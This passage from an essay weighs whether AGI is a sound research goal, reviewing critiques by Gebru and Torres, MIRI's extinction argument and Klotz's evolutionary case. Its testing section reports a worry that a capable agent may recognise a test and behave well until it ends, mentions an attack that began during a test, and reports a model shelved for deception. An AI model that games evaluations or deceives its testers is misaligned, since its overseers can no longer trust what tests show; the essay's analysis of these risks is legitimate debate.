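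*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) stretches the term "longtermist" further, applying it to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down is "a form of murder". Andreessen was thinking of car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and a person who cared only about the next ten years could make the same argument.

Even if the whole history were right, it would not show that AGI is a bad goal. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists still use. The ancestry matters if old prejudices survive in what researchers do today. Gebru and Torres point to the movements' preoccupation with IQ. Hendrycks and colleagues do take their tests from the tradition that produced IQ tests, and they admit that their examples are specific to English and to particular cultures. That is a good reason to examine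 the tests for bias, which doesn't require settling who influenced whom in 1957.

### Testing a system with no defined scope

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on any link between AI and eugenics. Nobody can list all the conditions that a general agent will face, so "one cannot design appropriate tests" for it (quoted in Jaiswal 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*). The training data make testing even harder because they are too large for the builders to document or even understand properly.

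A defender could answer that people already trust general intelligences that nobody has fully tested, such as doctors, whose exams can't cover every patient they will see. But examiners can rely on doctors being human. If a candidate sets a broken arm properly, they can assume she would treat a broken leg sensibly too. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, notes that people can make reasonable guesses even about other animals, because animals share some of our biology, but may not be able to do the same with AI. Doctors also can't run thousands of copies of themselves overnight, and hospitals can supervise and dismiss them.

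Cohen, Kolt and Bengio made a related case in *Science*, urging governments to plan for AI systems that nobody can safely test. They worry that a capable agent that makes long-term plans might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, which would make the test worthless. If the agent didn't hold back, the test itself could be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so the second danger is no longer hypothetical. Gebru regrets that Bengio has come to fear extinction, but the two agree about testing, which is some evidence that the argument doesn't depend on either one's view of the future.

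Tests are still useful despite this argument. OpenAI found enough deception in its tests of GPT-6.1 Astra to shelve the system. But while tests can show that a general system is unsafe, they can't show that it is safe for every use customers will find for it, which is what a company needs to know if it sells the system for every use.

### MIRI's objection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, does not object to the term "AGI". In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers accept that companies want AI general enough to do anything a person can do, and that this seems achievable. They wouldn't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They write that if the field builds superintelligence with anything like its current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

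They argue that AI will keep improving past the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and that these will very probably be the wrong ones. They also argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

The evidence for the first step is that computers have rarely stayed at the human level for long. In the board game Go, programs took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human games and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be, whereas a company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

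Go is a favourable example because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times in a few days. Testing a drug takes longer because patients need time to respond. So AI may quickly surpass people in mathematics but stay near the human level for longer in medicine. That would slow the process, but it wouldn't limit how far AI could eventually go.

The later steps are more doubtful, and MIRI's conclusion depends on all of them. If someone accepts the first step and gives each of the other three an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, the chance that all three hold is 51%, just enough to make extinction more likely than not. At 50% for each step, it drops to 12.5%. A moderate sceptic can therefore reject MIRI's conclusion and still reach about the same estimate as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. A critic has to be quite sure that at least one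 step fails before the figure is low enough to stop worrying about.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, raises doubts about leading arguments that AI could cause human extinction. It adds that if these doubts are right, problems such as poverty, global health and climate change may deserve more attention than speculative threats. Defenders of the labs can also point out that present models mostly do what people ask. But METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities, as MIRI would predict.

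The best reply to MIRI is that its claim is only about building superintelligence with something like current methods. A supporter of AGI could accept all of it and still conclude that AGI is the right goal but should be pursued later. Someone might also hope to build AGI and stop there. MIRI thinks that superintelligence would soon follow, since nothing in the technology would make a company stop. Companies would have to decide to stop, and each would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

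### Horseshoe crabs and general intelligence

If researchers solved alignment, MIRI's main objection would disappear. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, thinks a serious problem would remain, because general intelligence may, in the long run, harm whoever has it.

The argument starts from evolution. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, and cyanobacteria for about three billion. Intelligence does not seem to have helped in mass extinctions either. When an asteroid killed about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that could burrow or eat almost anything. Mammals' brains grew larger afterwards. Birds of larger-brained species have lower death rates, but larger-brained mammal species face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young.

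Klotz then argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that threatens the species that uses it. People took 290,000 years to invent agriculture and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. The same understanding that cures a disease can produce a worse one. An AGI would have the same problem even if it were perfectly aligned, and it might reach the dangerous stage much faster than people did.

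The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair to people, because horseshoe crabs are a group of species, many of them extinct, and cyanobacteria are a far larger group, while *Homo sapiens* is one species. Humans belong to the mammals, which also survived the asteroid. Klotz admits that anyone who looks only at living groups will overlook the unintelligent ones that died out. It is also unclear whether only intelligent species endanger themselves. Klotz credits cyanobacteria with filling the atmosphere with oxygen, but oxygen was poisonous to much of the life of the time, and some geologists think the change also froze most of the planet.

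Klotz considers five objections and finds one the most compelling, that an intelligent species might deflect an asteroid, which no crab can do. Klotz answers that no species has yet saved itself this way, and that people have so far invented new dangers faster than they have learned to control them. Nobody can know whether that will continue, because there is only one intelligent species to study. Klotz accepts that the evidence is only suggestive and doesn't ask researchers to abandon AI, but concludes that people who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable, rather than leaving others to show that they aren't.

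That conclusion doesn't depend on the fossils, because an aligned AGI would give its owner the power to do many things, some of them terrible, whatever the fossils show. Klotz's other argument doesn't depend on them either. An AGI might be conscious, and then its makers would owe it something like what parents owe a child, including some thought about whether its life would be good. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating conscious machines. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, that people shouldn't build machines to which they would have obligations.

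Klotz is also right that "Should we build AGI?" is a more basic question than "How do we align it?", and that researchers have mostly gone straight to the second. But nobody can answer them strictly in order. Someone could reasonably support building AGI if they thought alignment had a 99.9% chance of working, and might oppose it at 70%. Alignment research therefore helps answer the first question, as long as the researchers are prepared for the answer to be no.

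### What general models have achieved

The strongest evidence for AGI as a goal is that pursuing it has produced remarkable results, such as OpenAI's proof of a Millennium Prize problem and Claude Mythos Preview's discovery of software flaws. Companies achieved both by training general models, and people working only on theorem-proving or only on software probably would not have got as far as quickly.

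Sceptics who said that general models could not do original work have had to qualify that claim. At least in mathematics, there is now good reason to expect fluency in language to turn into scientific creativity. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* had argued that nobody had good reason to expect this. The mathematical results also weaken the charge that the pursuit of AGI produces mostly bad science, because a proof is either correct or incorrect.

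But nobody needed a definition of AGI to check that proof. Decades before the model existed, the mathematicians who posed the problem had stated exactly what would count as a solution. Solving such a problem is the kind of specific goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, and a general model turned out to be a good way to reach it. Building general models is different from aiming at AGI, though the companies do both.

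The other critiques don't depend on AGI being out of reach. The doubts about testing grow more serious as general systems become more capable and more people rely on them. MIRI's argument assumes that AGI is feasible, and every impressive result supports that assumption. Klotz's worry would hardly matter if nobody could build AGI. An AI's proof of a Millennium Prize problem doesn't give the public more say over what companies build next.

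It is also unclear how much of what people want from AGI depends on intelligence. Jaiswal notes that a lack of intelligence is not the only reason hunger and war persist. A superintelligence could design a cheaper solar panel, but it could not make governments agree on who should pay for it unless people gave it the power to overrule them. Some enthusiasts have proposed accelerating AI despite its demand for energy and water, in the hope that superintelligence will fix the climate. This looks like a poor bet because engineers already know how to build wind turbines, which suggests that technical knowledge is not all that is missing.

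### Other goals

Gebru and Torres argue that researchers should build well-defined tools for particular tasks. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, shows how valuable such a tool can be. Biologists can compare its predictions with shapes measured in a laboratory, and they don't have to worry that it will attack another company. But building only such tools would mean missing any discoveries that only general models could make, and after 2026 that loss no longer looks small.

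Narrow tools aren't automatically safe either. The Pandemic AI and Recursive AI that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could both be narrow systems. So a rule in favour of narrow tools would also have to specify which ones nobody should build.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues prefer many goals to one, but they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" if the field insists on a single aim. On its own, this aim is even vaguer than AGI. OpenAI could adopt it immediately, since its mission already says that AGI should benefit all of humanity. But they also propose a procedure in which people, as holders of rights rather than as customers, would debate what counts as a benefit and could hold developers to the answer. That would be a real change, though they don't explain which institution would carry it out, or what would happen if people in different countries gave different answers.

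Microsoft still aims to build AI that exceeds human ability, but on the condition that it always serves people. Mustafa Suleyman calls this "humanist superintelligence," and when he introduced the idea in November 2025, his examples included medical diagnosis and clean energy. If Microsoft built only a superhuman diagnostician, it would have the kind of tool that Gebru and Torres recommend. Doctors could check its diagnoses, and a hospital could switch it off. But if the company built a system that surpassed people at everything, MIRI's objection would apply in full. Microsoft's draft code ranks human control first, but that ranking would not by itself keep such a system under control.

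*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* describes a useful superintelligence that is also limited. A system with every possible kind of intelligence might need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change would come too late. A system that can identify the information relevant to a given problem would serve people better. This supports Suleyman's examples more than his choice of word, because such a system would exceed people at a few things and need not be general.

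These goals differ most in what would count as missing them. If a company promises a program that finds 95% of tumours and sends no more than 3% of healthy patients for further tests, a hospital can test whether the program meets those targets. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most paid work, and outsiders could at least argue about whether a system does that. A company that promises to benefit humanity, or to build humanist superintelligence, can always say that it is succeeding.
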